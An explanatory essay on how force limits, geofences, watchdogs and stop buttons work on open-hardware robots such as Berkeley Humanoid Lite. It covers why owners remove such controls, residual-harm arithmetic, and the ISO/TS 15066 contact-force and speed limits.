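# Safety controls on open-hardware robots: what force limits, geofences and monitoring can do when the owner can change everything

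## Open robots and the safety controls placed on them

An open robot is one whose makers publish its hardware designs and control software and leave the owner free to change both. Anyone with the files, a 3D printer and enough time can build one, rewrite its code and share the altered version. Most robots on sale are not open. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, does one job, runs its manufacturer's code and gives the owner no approved way to alter its hardware.

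Calo (2011), in *Open Robotics*, gave this difference an early legal definition. A closed robot has a set function, runs only proprietary software and does not allow physical changes by the consumer. An open robot combines "nondedicated use, nondiscriminatory software, and modular design", meaning that it has no single fixed job, runs programs from anyone, and lets its owner add or swap parts. His model example was the e-puck, a small Swiss-designed robot for teaching and research. He counted iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's first AIBO robot pet as closed, though customers pressed both companies until iRobot released a programmable version and Sony opened up the AIBO.

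Calo was writing about robots that people buy, but people now download the designs for many open robots and build them, so open hardware needs a definition too. Under OSHWA's *Definition*, the standard wording from the Open Source Hardware Association, hardware is open source when anyone may study, modify, distribute, make and sell the design, and when the design files come in the format best suited to changing them. The format matters because a builder can do little with a photograph of a circuit board, but with the layout file she can order the board or a modified version of it.

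### Open in which part?

A robot can be open in some parts and closed in others, and a single command passes through several of them. When an operator pushes a joystick forward, an app turns the push into a request for a certain walking speed. The controller, the software (sometimes a learned model) that determines how the robot moves, calculates where each joint should go next. Middleware, which carries messages between programs, delivers those targets. At each joint, a small circuit board runs firmware, software stored in the device's own chips, which sets how much current the motor gets. The motor electronics supply that current, and the motor turns a gearbox that swings the leg.

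A robot's body is open if its parts list and editable drawings are available. Its motor electronics are open if the circuit layout is published, or at least if anyone can buy and reprogram the board. Firmware is open if people can read the source code and the chip accepts modified versions. The controller is open if its code is available, along with the trained weights (the numbers set during training) if a model makes the decisions. The operator's app only needs its code to be available.

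Robotics has had open middleware for about twenty years, mainly ROS (the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is mostly a shared way for programs to exchange messages). Open middleware can make a robot look more open than it is. The developer of an open robot called 3we argued in a 2026 forum post, *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI*, that most platforms are open in their middleware, partly open in their algorithms and models, and closed in their hardware. The post's example was the TurtleBot, a common teaching robot: users can write programs for it but cannot make a new motor controller. Another forum member replied that they can for the TurtleBot 3, so the pattern has exceptions and openness has to be judged model by model.

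Some robots combine open middleware with closed motors, for example Universal Robots' industrial arms. ROS Index's *Universal Robots ROS2 Driver* describes an open-source driver that lets researchers control the arm from their own programs. The driver supports pausing at an emergency stop and slowing automatically to stay within the arm's safety settings. If a user makes a fork (a modified copy) of the driver without the slowing, the arm still has its own safety system. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, that system limits joint speed, tool force, momentum and several other quantities, and exceeding a limit triggers a "Stop Category 0", which cuts power to the motors immediately.

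Whoever installs the arm chooses its limits, and the company warns that badly chosen limits leave hazards in place and that the system does not protect the gripper or other tool on the end. But the open driver does not give the owner the program that enforces the limits, and choosing a limit gives much less control than rewriting that program would.

### Berkeley Humanoid Lite

Berkeley Humanoid Lite, designed at the University of California, Berkeley, is a small, fully open robot with two legs and two arms. In *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite*, Chi, Liao and colleagues (2025) released the hardware design, the code inside the motor boards, and the software for training and running the controller. The robot weighs 16 kg and is 0.8 m tall, though press accounts, including an interview with Chi in Tech Briefs, put the height at about one metre. The parts cost $4,312 at US prices and $3,236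 at Chinese prices.

About four fifths of the US total goes on 22 actuators, ten large and twelve small, each combining a motor, a gearbox and a driver board. The motors are made for drones, and the $19 driver boards come from ordinary electronics suppliers. The gearboxes are made on a desktop 3D printer in PLA, a common printing plastic. Plastic gears are weak, so the team chose a cycloidal design, in which a lobed disc wobbles inside a ring and spreads the load over many teeth at once. In a 60-hour test, with one actuator repeatedly lifting a half-kilogram pendulum, efficiency held up while the play in the gears slowly grew. A small Intel PC in the torso exchanges messages with the actuators 250 times a second and runs the learned walking controller 25 times a second. The battery lasts about half an hour.

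Chi and colleagues report test results for joint strength but don't list a maximum torque for each joint. They loaded the larger actuator up to 20 newton-metres (Nm). Across six copies of it, the torque delivered stayed within 0.5 Nm of the torque commanded. For scale, a joint turning with 20 Nm pushes with 80 newtons, roughly the weight of 8 kg, at a point 25 cm from its axis. Anyone setting limits for this robot should treat 20 Nm as a tested value, not as the peak. The robot walked on only 30% of its actuators' torque limit, which implies a good deal of spare strength. The team takes this as a sign that the same actuators could drive a bigger robot, and illustrates an adult-sized version with legs lengthened by carbon-fibre tubes.

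### Why people want robots like this

The most obvious reason to choose an open robot is price. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026), a newer open design, costs around $2,500 in parts, though so far it is only a pair of legs, with the upper body still to come. Some closed humanoids are cheap too, but Chi and colleagues write that the closed designs of the H1 and G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, restrict changes and complicate repairs. On the Berkeley robot, a builder can print another gearbox and swap it in. Chi told Tech Briefs that a novice would need about a week to build the whole robot, and that people in the project's chat groups were already posting pictures of finished ones.

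Researchers also want open robots so that they can check each other's work. To rerun another laboratory's experiment, they need to be able to rebuild its robot. Closed firmware makes it harder to match a simulator to the real motors closely enough for a controller trained in simulation to work on the real machine. With open code, anybody can read the part that enforces a limit and find mistakes in it, whereas customers of a closed product have to trust that it works.

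Calo argued that open robots could do for the robotics industry what open computers did for personal computing, which succeeded because of programs written by outsiders. He also noted that robots, unlike PCs, can injure people directly, and he feared that the resulting lawsuits would push investors back towards closed machines.

Openness also has engineering drawbacks. One person replied to the 3we post that open hardware and firmware usually means hardware short of the state of the art, and the developer accepted this trade-off. *OpenScout v1.1 mobile robot* (2025), a paper on another open robot, describes a problem that bears more directly on safety. Available components change over time, so a single review of a design is not enough, but most contributions are small modifications for which full peer review is not possible. A robot that someone builds may therefore differ in many small ways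 from the design an expert checked. The OpenScout team found closed components inside an open design especially vulnerable, and would like to see open versions of parts as basic as the wheels.

### Three controls and where they sit

A safety control is any measure meant to prevent a robot from causing harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists three common software controls: limits on speed and torque, virtual fences, and monitoring for faults.

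A force limit is a cap on how hard or fast a robot may push or strike. Inside an electric joint it is usually a cap on current, because the two go together:

joint torque ≈ motor constant × current × gear ratio × gearbox efficiency

The Berkeley gearbox has an efficiency of about 0.9 under most conditions. MAB Robotics, a maker of motor drives, describes its cap on motor current as the last limit in the control scheme that the user can set. The motor gets no more current than the cap allows, whatever the app or the controller commands. The robot's body can also limit force, through a weak motor or a springy joint that absorbs shocks.

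A geofence is a software boundary that warns about or blocks movement into a mapped area. The safety planes on a Universal Robots arm work similarly at workbench scale. The installer defines a plane in space, and the arm slows down before reaching it. A geofence needs a map and a way for the robot to locate itself on it. Berkeley Humanoid Lite's parts list includes a motion sensor and joint encoders but no camera, laser scanner or satellite receiver, so a builder who wanted a geofence would first have to add some means of positioning.

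Monitoring means watching the robot while it runs and stepping in when something goes wrong. A person with a stop button can do this, or a very simple circuit. MAB Robotics' drives have a watchdog timer that shuts down the motor output if no message arrives for 250 milliseconds, in case a cable has broken. The user can set the delay from 1 to 2,000 milliseconds, or set it to zero to turn the timer off, which the company recommends against. On the 3we robot, the stop button cuts motor power through a relay, a physical switch that software cannot override. In a post, 3we's developer calls a button that only signals the software to stop sending commands "an honor system".

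Laid out in the order in which a command travels, with the Berkeley robot as the example, the parts and controls look like this:

| Part | On Berkeley Humanoid Lite | Controls that can sit here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's app | Walking-speed commands, or hand-held controllers that steer the arms | Warnings, a software stop |
| Controller | Learned walking model on the PC in the torso | Geofence, speed caps, a safety filter (a program that checks each command and changes it if it would break a limit) |
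| Motor firmware | Open code on each driver board | Force limit as a cap on current or torque, watchdog timer |
| Motor electronics and power | $19 boards and a battery | Stop button that cuts the power |
| Body | Printed gearboxes, drone motors, aluminium torso | Force limit by construction: small motors, low weight, soft parts |
| Outside the robot | People and equipment nearby | Monitoring by an observer |

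All of these controls come into use at the deployment layer, the stage when somebody sets up and uses a finished robot, as distinct from designing it, training its model or making its parts. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) similarly treat deployment as one stage in a robot's life, alongside data collection, model design, training and hardware design, and call for safety work at every stage. Kojima and colleagues put torque limits and virtual fences in the phase before deployment, which makes sense for a product that leaves the factory with its limits already set. On an open robot, the person who prints the gearbox may also choose the torque limit later, so that choice falls at the deployment layer, along with everything else about how the robot runs.

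### When the owner can change the control

The maker of a closed product can write a limit into its firmware and may add a firmware lock, a technical measure that stops the owner from replacing the software. On Berkeley Humanoid Lite, loading the motor firmware is one of the assembly steps. The project's *Flashing the Motor Controllers* has the builder enter each actuator's settings in a source file and load the result onto the board. It advises starting with a small torque limit when first moving a motor, to gain confidence in how it behaves. This is sensible advice, but the owner sets the limit and, because the firmware is open, can also change the code that applies it.

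The owner can change the robot's body as easily as its controls. Chi and colleagues measured a stiffness of about 319 Nm per radian in their PLA gearbox, compared with about 1,468 that other researchers had found for a similar gearbox in carbon-fibre-reinforced plastic. They attribute the difference to the material, which a builder can change by loading a different spool into the printer. Lengthening the legs matters more. If a leg doubles in length and its joints turn at the same rate, the foot moves twice as fast, so a joint-speed cap that was reasonable for the small robot can be too high for the tall one.

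How much this matters depends partly on whether the owner is careful, careless or determined to do harm. But even a careful owner has to keep the safety controls in place herself. Hugging Face's team tells builders that safety checks and a reliable power cutoff are essential before a learned controller runs on the real robot, but the robot can walk without the cutoff.

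## Deciding whom a control must deal with

A control that the owner can remove may still be useful, depending on who the owner is and what might go wrong. A torque cap on a household robot protects the owner's children as long as she leaves the cap in place, but it won't stop an owner who wants the robot to hit somebody, since he can raise the cap first. Designers therefore have to decide early which users a control is for and which harm it should prevent.

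For most purposes, users fall into three groups. Careful users keep a control on. Careless users switch it off because it gets in their way, without meaning anyone harm. Determined users set out to do harm. One person can belong to different groups at different times. For example, an engineer may keep the torque cap on at a school demonstration and turn it off in the lab.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sorts drone pilots in much the same way. Its guide is part of ICAO's *Recommended Mitigation Efforts for Unmanned Aircraft System Threats at Airports* (2026), a paper that the United States presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The guide separates pilots who are careless or clueless, those who are reckless or negligent, and those who are "nefarious". It recommends cheap measures against the first two groups, such as signs, staff training and better fences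 around an airport's unused land. The TSA reasons that if there are fewer of these pilots, airports can put their scarce resources into finding attackers. By the same reasoning, a robot control can be useful even if no attacker would respect it.

### Careful, careless and determined users

Few people count careful users, because little happens around them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, did so for cars. Its researchers checked nearly 2,400 vehicles that owners had brought in for service around Washington, D.C., and found that drivers had left the lane departure system on in 87% of them, up from 51% in a similar study eight years earlier (*Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, 2024). Some of those drivers may never have opened the settings menu, but the control works just as well for them.

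The design of a control affects how many people behave carefully. Between the two studies, many carmakers moved the off switch from a button into a menu, and several replaced beeps with a vibrating seat or steering wheel. Speed warnings varied even more, with drivers keeping visual ones on in 71% of cars and audible ones in only 14%. The cars differed in other ways too, so the noise may not account for the whole gap, but it seems unlikely that most people who buy cars with audible warnings are reckless.

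The best evidence on careless users comes from factories. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that the German accident insurers ran between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them workplace safety specialists, estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they knew, 17.2% temporarily for a particular task and 10% permanently. These figures are estimates by people who chose to answer a questionnaire, not the results of inspections. Still, a quarter of the respondents knew of an accident that a defeated safeguard had caused.

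Respondents most often said that workers defeat safeguards during troubleshooting (63.3%), setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In all of these tasks, a worker needs to watch the machine move from close by, and the guard blocks the view or stops the machine. People who build their own robots do a lot of setup and troubleshooting. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines where managers tolerated the practice and 22.9% where they did not.

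Consumers remove limits too. In Cyprus Mail's *Tampered electric bicycles clock triple the legal speed, police warn* (2026), importers said their e-bikes are limited to 25 km/h when sold, but that buyers easily unlock them and reach up to three times that speed.

Brading's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch* describes a drone pilot who is harder to classify. In November 2024 he flew over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California after the launch of a US intelligence satellite. He admitted installing software that overrode the drone's built-in altitude limit, and investigators found that he had discussed such hacks on a social media app. Federal authorities called the case a threat to national security, but he pleaded guilty to an airspace violation, and Brading mentions no attack. He went to more trouble than a careless user normally would, yet nothing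 public shows that he meant to hurt anyone. A designer who expects many users like him should assume that a simple software limit will not stop them, whatever their motives.

### Open robotics software in weapons

Some determined users are backed by armies. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) collects cases in which open robotics software ended up in weapons or military systems.

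Ukrainian manufacturers now widely use Betaflight, an open-source flight control program for multirotor drones, in kamikaze drones. Righetti and Boulanin write that non-state armed groups such as the Islamic State have combined commercial drones with open-source software for almost a decade to mount attacks and counter no-fly zones.

ROS, the open middleware, has an official military offshoot called ROS-Military, or ROS-M. *ROS-Military* (Towler and Bries, 2018) describes the programme's aim as a central registry of defence-related robot components, with common standards, that later autonomous vehicles can build on. According to Robotics and Automation News (2021), the US government built ROS-M on the first version of ROS, which let the Defense Department benefit from open-source development while tightly controlling the code it took in.

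Righetti and Boulanin warn that military use "does not necessarily equate misuse", and many people would put Ukraine's defence and ROS-M on a different moral footing from the Islamic State. But the cases present a similar problem to somebody designing a control, because open-source terms let anyone reuse the code. Neither the Ukrainian firms nor the Pentagon had to defeat a control to do so. If Betaflight had shipped with a geofence, a manufacturer could have left it out when compiling its own version.

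None of the cases on the list involves a walking robot. Drones may come first because misusing flight control software takes little extra work and a machine that can fly somewhere can do harm on a larger scale. Righetti and Boulanin give these reasons for ranking the software above an open surgical robot. A small humanoid like the Berkeley robot would also rank well below a drone, at least for now.

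### How much harm is left

A short formula shows how far the mix of users matters. Let h be a group's share of the harm that would happen without the control, e the fraction of harm that the control prevents while it is in place, and r the share of the group that removes it. The fraction of harm that remains is

R = Σ h × (1 − e × (1 − r))

A fraction 1 − r of each group keeps the control, which prevents a fraction e of their harm, so the group's harm falls by a fraction e × (1 − r). The remaining fraction is weighted by h and summed over the three groups. The numbers below are invented, with e set at 0.8.

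| Group | h | r | Harm left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Careless | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Determined | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.38 |

The control prevents about 62% of the harm even though nearly every determined user removes it. If the same control is fitted to a robot for which careful users account for 0.1 of the harm, careless users for 0.2 and determined users for 0.7, R rises to about 0.77. The control then prevents only 23% of the harm, although each group behaves as before.

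Because the shares h add up to 1, the formula simplifies to R = 1 − e × (1 − Σhr). The sum Σhr is the share of harm that comes from people who have removed the control, which is 0.22 in the first example and 0.71 in the second. Even a perfect control, with e = 1, leaves that much harm. Perfecting the force limit on the second robot would therefore lower R only from 0.77 to 0.71.

A stricter control can also lead people to remove it. If a new limit in the first example prevented 95% of harm instead of 80%, but annoyed careless users so much that 40% of them switched it off instead of 20%, R would be 0.37, which is hardly any gain.

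The hardest input to find is h, which depends on the type of harm. The careful and careless groups probably cause nearly all injuries to fingers caught in a joint. For deliberate attacks, the determined group's share is 1 by definition, and R is 0.96 with the numbers above. A designer should calculate R separately for each type of harm, because a single average would not describe either case.

Drone enforcement records give some idea of who causes trouble, but they are skewed because they include only people the authorities managed to find, and competent attackers try to avoid being caught. The FAA (2026), the US aviation regulator, listed fines for 18 drone operations and action against eight pilots' licences. Its examples include a drone flown over a festival crowd, another flown near aircraft fighting a wildfire, and one that became entangled with a paraglider. The Justice Department's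 *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* describes a pilot who hit and damaged a firefighting plane during the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025. He was charged with unsafe operation. Most of these cases look like ordinary carelessness, and there is no mention in these accounts of pilots switching off a control.

Setting r to the share of users who remove a control can be misleading, because those users may well be the ones who needed it most. *Users of modified pedelecs* (Bucsuházy, Vedra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,006 Czech e-bike riders and found that about 10% had a bike modified to go faster than the legal limit. Those riders also did worse on helmet use, drinking before riding and crash history. In such cases, r should be the share of the group's harm that the removers cause, which can be much larger than their share of the headcount.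 If the 20% of careless users who remove the control cause 40% of that group's harm, R in the first example is 0.47, not 0.38.

### When one bypass serves everyone

So far r has been a fixed number, but it can jump when someone publishes a way round the control. The standard account of this comes from work on copy protection. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, written in 2002 by Biddle, England and two colleagues, is about whether technology could stop people sharing music and films. All four worked at Microsoft but wrote in their own names.

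Biddle and colleagues argue that when a company sells a protected product to thousands or millions of buyers, some of them will have the skill to defeat the protection. People copy things when copying is possible and interesting, and fast networks connect them, so one expert's success reaches people who have no skill at all. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak in this respect if a break worked out on one device also works on every other device of its type ("break-once, break everywhere"), and strong if it does not. The DVD scrambling system was their example of a weak system. Code for undoing it spread through websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such code.

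The security expert Bruce Schneier has drawn the parallel with machines that make physical things. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), he called New York's proposal to make printers refuse gun parts "the same problem as DRM" (digital rights management, or copy protection). In both cases, he wrote, the law tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things. His brief post does not work through the sharing argument, so the case for that argument rests on Biddle and colleagues.

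The controls on an open robot look even weaker than those on a DVD player, because nobody has to break anything to remove them. A fork without the limit is as easy to publish as any other, and code-hosting sites already let people search for such forks.

The effect on r is clearer if r is split into the share of a group that wants to remove the control and the share of those people who can. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of careless users want to remove the control but only a third of them know how, which gives the r of 0.2 used above. If an easy removal tool lets all of them do it, r rises to 0.6 and R rises from 0.38 to about 0.57. In this example the whole increase in R comes from careless users, who mean no harm, because 95% of the determined group had already removed the control.

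The split also limits the argument, because a shared tool helps only people who want to remove a control and so cannot push r above their number. If a force limit never interferes with ordinary work, few people will look for the fork that lacks it. Biddle and colleagues similarly advised music sellers to compete with illegal copies on convenience and price, because stronger protection makes the legal copy less attractive.

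Their paper contains another limit, less often quoted. If people share only within small, isolated groups, even a weak protection is "highly effective", because a way to break it does not spread beyond the group. Open robot projects are small but not isolated. The Berkeley robot's builders, for instance, already have chat groups.

Biddle and colleagues expected companies to be less of a problem than consumers, since companies mostly try to stay legal and police their own networks. That may hold for pirated films, but it does not carry over to safety. In the DGUV survey, half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and a fifth had seen the machine manufacturer's own staff defeat one.

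### Where sharing software is not enough

A robot's control has to be removed from each robot separately, whereas a song's copy protection has to be removed only once for everyone to be able to play it. How much work removal takes depends on where the control is.

A download can change a force limit set in firmware, but not one set by the strength of the motor. New software might get the Berkeley robot somewhat above the tested 20 Nm, but a much stronger leg needs different motors, drivers and gears, and someone has to buy them, fit them and get the robot walking again. A sturdier gearbox can be shared as a file and printed, but the motors still have to come from a supplier.

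If defeating a control takes extra hardware, people can also make a business of selling it. ZIV (2025), the German bicycle industry association, has campaigned for years against cheap tuning kits that take e-bikes past 25 km/h. The seller has done the difficult work, so the buyer needs no electronics skills. Germany had more than 11 million e-bikes by the end of 2023, which makes the kits worth selling. No open humanoid has nearly that many owners, so a builder who wants a stronger one is more likely to have to modify it herself. That protection would weaken if the robots became popular.

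Righetti and Boulanin seem to give different answers in different places about how much skill an attacker still needs. In IEEE Spectrum, they write that cheap drones, spare parts, 3D printers and open software let people with little money or technical background easily repurpose robots for military use. In their longer paper, they add that openly accessible work is not always easy to misuse, and that without proper testing and documentation even experts may struggle to reuse data and algorithms. These claims can both be true, because a mature, well-documented drone package is close to ready for use, while a research controller for a home-built walking robot may need weeks of work before it runs on a second copy of the same design, particularly if the second builder used different plastic.

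The same determined user can therefore have a different r for different harms. A fair guess is 0.95 for making an existing robot move faster than its software allows. r should be a good deal lower for making the robot strong enough to do something its motors cannot do, because that takes more than motivation and the file.

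## Limiting force and speed

Most published limits on a robot's force or speed come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for factory robots working next to people. It lists the maximum force and pressure that a robot should put on each region of the body. In 2025 ISO moved this material into ISO 10218-2, its main safety standard for robot installations. The contact limits went into an annex unchanged, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli's *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026).

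ISO (2025) labels that annex "informative", meaning it is guidance and not a requirement. The standard is for workplaces staffed by adults and excludes places open to the public, so it does not cover schools or living rooms. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers with the same table of limits, also excludes household robots. Someone building an open robot at home can still start from these limits, but they were written for workplaces.

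### Pinning and brief impact

The permitted force depends on whether the robot can clamp a body part against something or the body part is free to recoil. The specification's definitions, reprinted on the website Certifico, call the first kind of contact "quasi-static" and the second "transient". A hand may take 140 newtons (N) when pinned and 280 N in a brief impact, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a lasting one. The limit for a pinned face is 65 N, roughly the weight of 6.6 kg. The limit is no higher for a brief blow to the head, and DGUV wants designers to rule out contact with the head.

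A robot has to meet limits on both force and pressure. A padded forearm may press on the back of a hand with 100 N and stay within both. The same force through a printed edge with a contact area of 0.4 cm² produces a pressure of 250 N/cm², above the limit of about 190 to 200 N/cm² for that spot. DGUV notes that pressure is usually the deciding limit when a tool clamps a hand.

People disagree about whether some contacts count as pinning or as brief impacts, for which the permitted force is twice as high. Suppose an arm presses a hand against a table, detects the contact and springs back within half a second. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) points out that this is pinning by the definition, since the hand was trapped, but that other wording in the specification makes it a brief impact because it was over so quickly. DGUV allows a short peak during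 clamping to reach the brief-impact limit, but the lasting force has to stay under the pinning limit.

### The pain studies behind the limits

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small block against 29 spots on the bodies of 100 adults until each person first felt pain. The published limits are the third quartile of the results, so three quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below the limit. The pain was slight, but the term "pain threshold" might suggest a level that hardly anyone would notice.

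The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's researchers took them from a review of 180 publications, aiming to stay below the forces that cause even minor injuries. They took the factor of two for brief impacts from two earlier papers. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call these limits preliminary and set out to replace them with limits based on measurements.

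The tests covered 112 people at 28 spots on the body. For pinning, an operator turned a crank that pushed a foam-covered disc or a metal block into the body until the volunteer stopped the test. For impacts, a pendulum hit the volunteer a little faster each time until they reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up before a blow. The table compares the resulting limits for blunt contact, again set at the third quartile, with the ISO figures.

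| Spot tested | ISO, pinned (N) | Behrens, pinned (N) | ISO, brief impact (N) | Behrens, brief impact (N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaw muscle (face) | 65 | 40 | none | 70 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 60 | 420 | 100 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 280 | 250 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 260 | 260 |

The two sets agree fairly well for hands and shins, but on the face and trunk the ISO limits are much higher than the forces at which people reported pain. The ISO limits are meant to prevent injury, while Behrens and colleagues measured pain. They cite early studies in which bruising or swelling began at roughly three times the pain threshold, and none of their own volunteers was even slightly injured. A robot that pressed on an adult's jaw with 65 N would therefore probably cause pain but not injury.

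That reassurance applies only to people like those tested. The volunteers were between 16 and 67 and had passed a health check. Only about 20 took part in each head test, and the physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous. The 80 N figure for the breastbone is for a group that is 70% male, and the same statistical model gives about 51 N for a group of women. Neither study covers small children, whom a home robot may well meet.

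The Mainz pressures are also open to doubt. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 people, the Mainz figures were on average almost three times as high as theirs. A separate study of 90 men got results much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues. Eleven people is a small group, but the discrepancy suggests that the pressure limits are too high. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the newer measurements have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

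### From force to speed

A force limit for impacts has to become a speed limit, because by the time the robot feels the collision much of the force has already arrived. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion step by step. Let a robot with effective mass m_R hit a body part with effective mass m_H at speed v. The tissue compresses until the two move together. By then the collision has taken ½μv² out of the motion, where μ is the combined effective mass:

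1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

If the tissue acts like a spring of stiffness k, this energy equals F²/2k, where F is the peak force. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's inputs. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The robot's effective mass is its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts.

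For an arm with 1 kg of moving parts and no payload, m_R is 0.5 kg and μ is 0.27 kg. With F at 280 N, the arm may move at about 2.0 m/s. For an arm with 10 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg payload, m_R is 6 kg, μ is 0.55 kg, and the speed is about 1.4 m/s. The permitted speed falls by only about 30%, although m_R is 12 times larger, because a free hand is light enough for the arm to knock aside. Even an infinitely heavy robot could move at 1.3 m/s.

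If the hand is against a table, it cannot move aside, so μ becomes the robot's whole effective mass and weight matters a great deal:

| Contact | 1 kg arm, no payload | 10 kg arm, 1 kg payload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free hand, 280 N | 2.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Hand against a table, 280 N peak | 1.4 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Hand against a table, 140 N | 0.72 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Face, 65 N | 0.35 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

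The face has no brief-impact limit, so its row uses the pinning limit, with a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a head mass of 4.4 kg. A robot tall enough to reach a seated person's face, or any robot near a toddler, would have to move very slowly to stay within that limit.

Building a light arm reduces the force of a collision, but the arm still needs a speed cap. *Design of a low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes ARMADA, an open two-armed robot with 3D-printed links. Each arm has 1.09 kg of moving mass, compared with 18 kg for the Franka Panda, a common research arm. By the formula, an ARMADA arm may hit a free hand at up to about 1.9 m/s, but it can reach 6.16 m/s, where the calculated force is about 900 N.

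### From torque to squeezing force

When a robot pins someone slowly, speed matters little and joint torque matters most. The force is

F = τ / r

where τ is the joint's torque and r is the distance from the joint's axis to the line along which the robot pushes. A joint with 3 Nm pushes with 10 N at 0.3 m. The 20 Nm to which Chi and colleagues tested the larger Berkeley actuator gives 67 N at the same distance, slightly above the face limit and less than half the hand limit.

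One robot walked using 30% of its torque limit. If that limit were 20 Nm, walking would take about 6 Nm per joint. A builder could then cap each joint a little above 6 Nm, which would limit its squeezing force to roughly 20 N at 0.3 m from the joint. Getting up after a fall or recovering from a stumble would probably need more torque, so the builder would have to test how low the cap can go.

*AGILOped* (Ficht, Denninger and Behnke) presents another open humanoid, 110 cm tall and weighing 14.5 kg, with stronger joints. Its actuators can sustain 18 Nm, their rated torque, and peak at 40 Nm. The rated torque produces 60 N at 0.3 m from the joint, which is within the face limit, but the peak produces 133 N, twice that limit. A designer checking contact forces should use the peak torque.

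| Joint torque | Force at 0.3 m | Force at 0.1 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 Nm | 10 N | 30 N |
| 6 Nm | 20 N | 60 N |
| 20 Nm | 67 N | 200 N |
| 40 Nm | 133 N | 400 N |

The right-hand column is the worrying one because a finger caught near an elbow or knee is much closer to the joint's axis than the robot's hand or foot is. A torque that seems harmless at the robot's fingertips can therefore push the force on that finger past the hand limit. Only a cover over the joint, or a gap too wide to pinch, prevents this well. A torque cap also doesn't limit the force from the robot's own weight. If the 16 kg Berkeley robot toppled and came to rest on someone's hand, it could press with up to 157 N even with its motors off.

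### What measurements on real robots show

The speed formula ignores the energy that tissue absorbs, which makes its limit lower than necessary. It also ignores the motors, which may keep pushing after contact, and that would make the limit too high. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) tested how much these omissions matter by recording 2,250 collisions between three industrial robots and a gauge that imitates the back of a hand.

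Their most relevant result for open robots comes from the KUKA iiwa, a 22 kg arm that normally stops when its joint sensors detect an unexpected load. With that function off and no protective skin, a pinned gauge measured over 500 N, the top of its range, even at low speeds. The tests started at 0.2 m/s, where the formula predicts about 170 N. The force was probably higher because the arm kept driving toward a target on the far side of the gauge. A Berkeley-style walking controller also sends target positions to the joints, so a blocked limb would keep pushing until it reached the torque cap.

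A tighter force setting did little on its own. On the UR10e, an arm from Universal Robots, Svarny and colleagues compared the least restrictive of four safety presets with a much stricter one, which cut the permitted tool force from 250 N to 120 N and the permitted momentum by a factor of ten. Peak force in pinning tests fell by only 7% on average. The first peak comes mostly from the arm's motion before the controller has reacted, when the force setting cannot yet slow the arm.

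Stopping quickly worked better. When a pressure-sensitive skin triggered the arm's emergency stop, peak force fell by 56%. The joints then locked, so the arm kept clamping the gauge, though with less than 140 N. Padding alone cut the peak by about 40% when the gauge was free to move, but by only 6% when it was pinned. The commercial skin costs €9,000 to €16,000, more than twice as much as all the parts of the Berkeley robot. Ordinary foam would provide some of the cushioning for far less money, but it would not signal the arm to stop.

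The formula was too strict in some set-ups, where the arm could move at four times the prescribed speed and still comply with the force limits. In others it underestimated the impact, and the UR10e hit as though its effective mass were 60 kg rather than the calculated 12.5 kg. The researchers conclude that nothing can replace measurements on the actual installation. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) explains that a body limit alone cannot predict the load on the person, because that load depends jointly on the robot's mechanics, its controller and how the contact unfolds.

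A single average can also mislead. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 60 real impacts at 0.4 m/s averaged 98 N, below the 140 N limit for a pinned hand, with a spread of 44 N. If that spread is a standard deviation, the limit is only about one deviation above the mean, and roughly one impact in six would exceed it.

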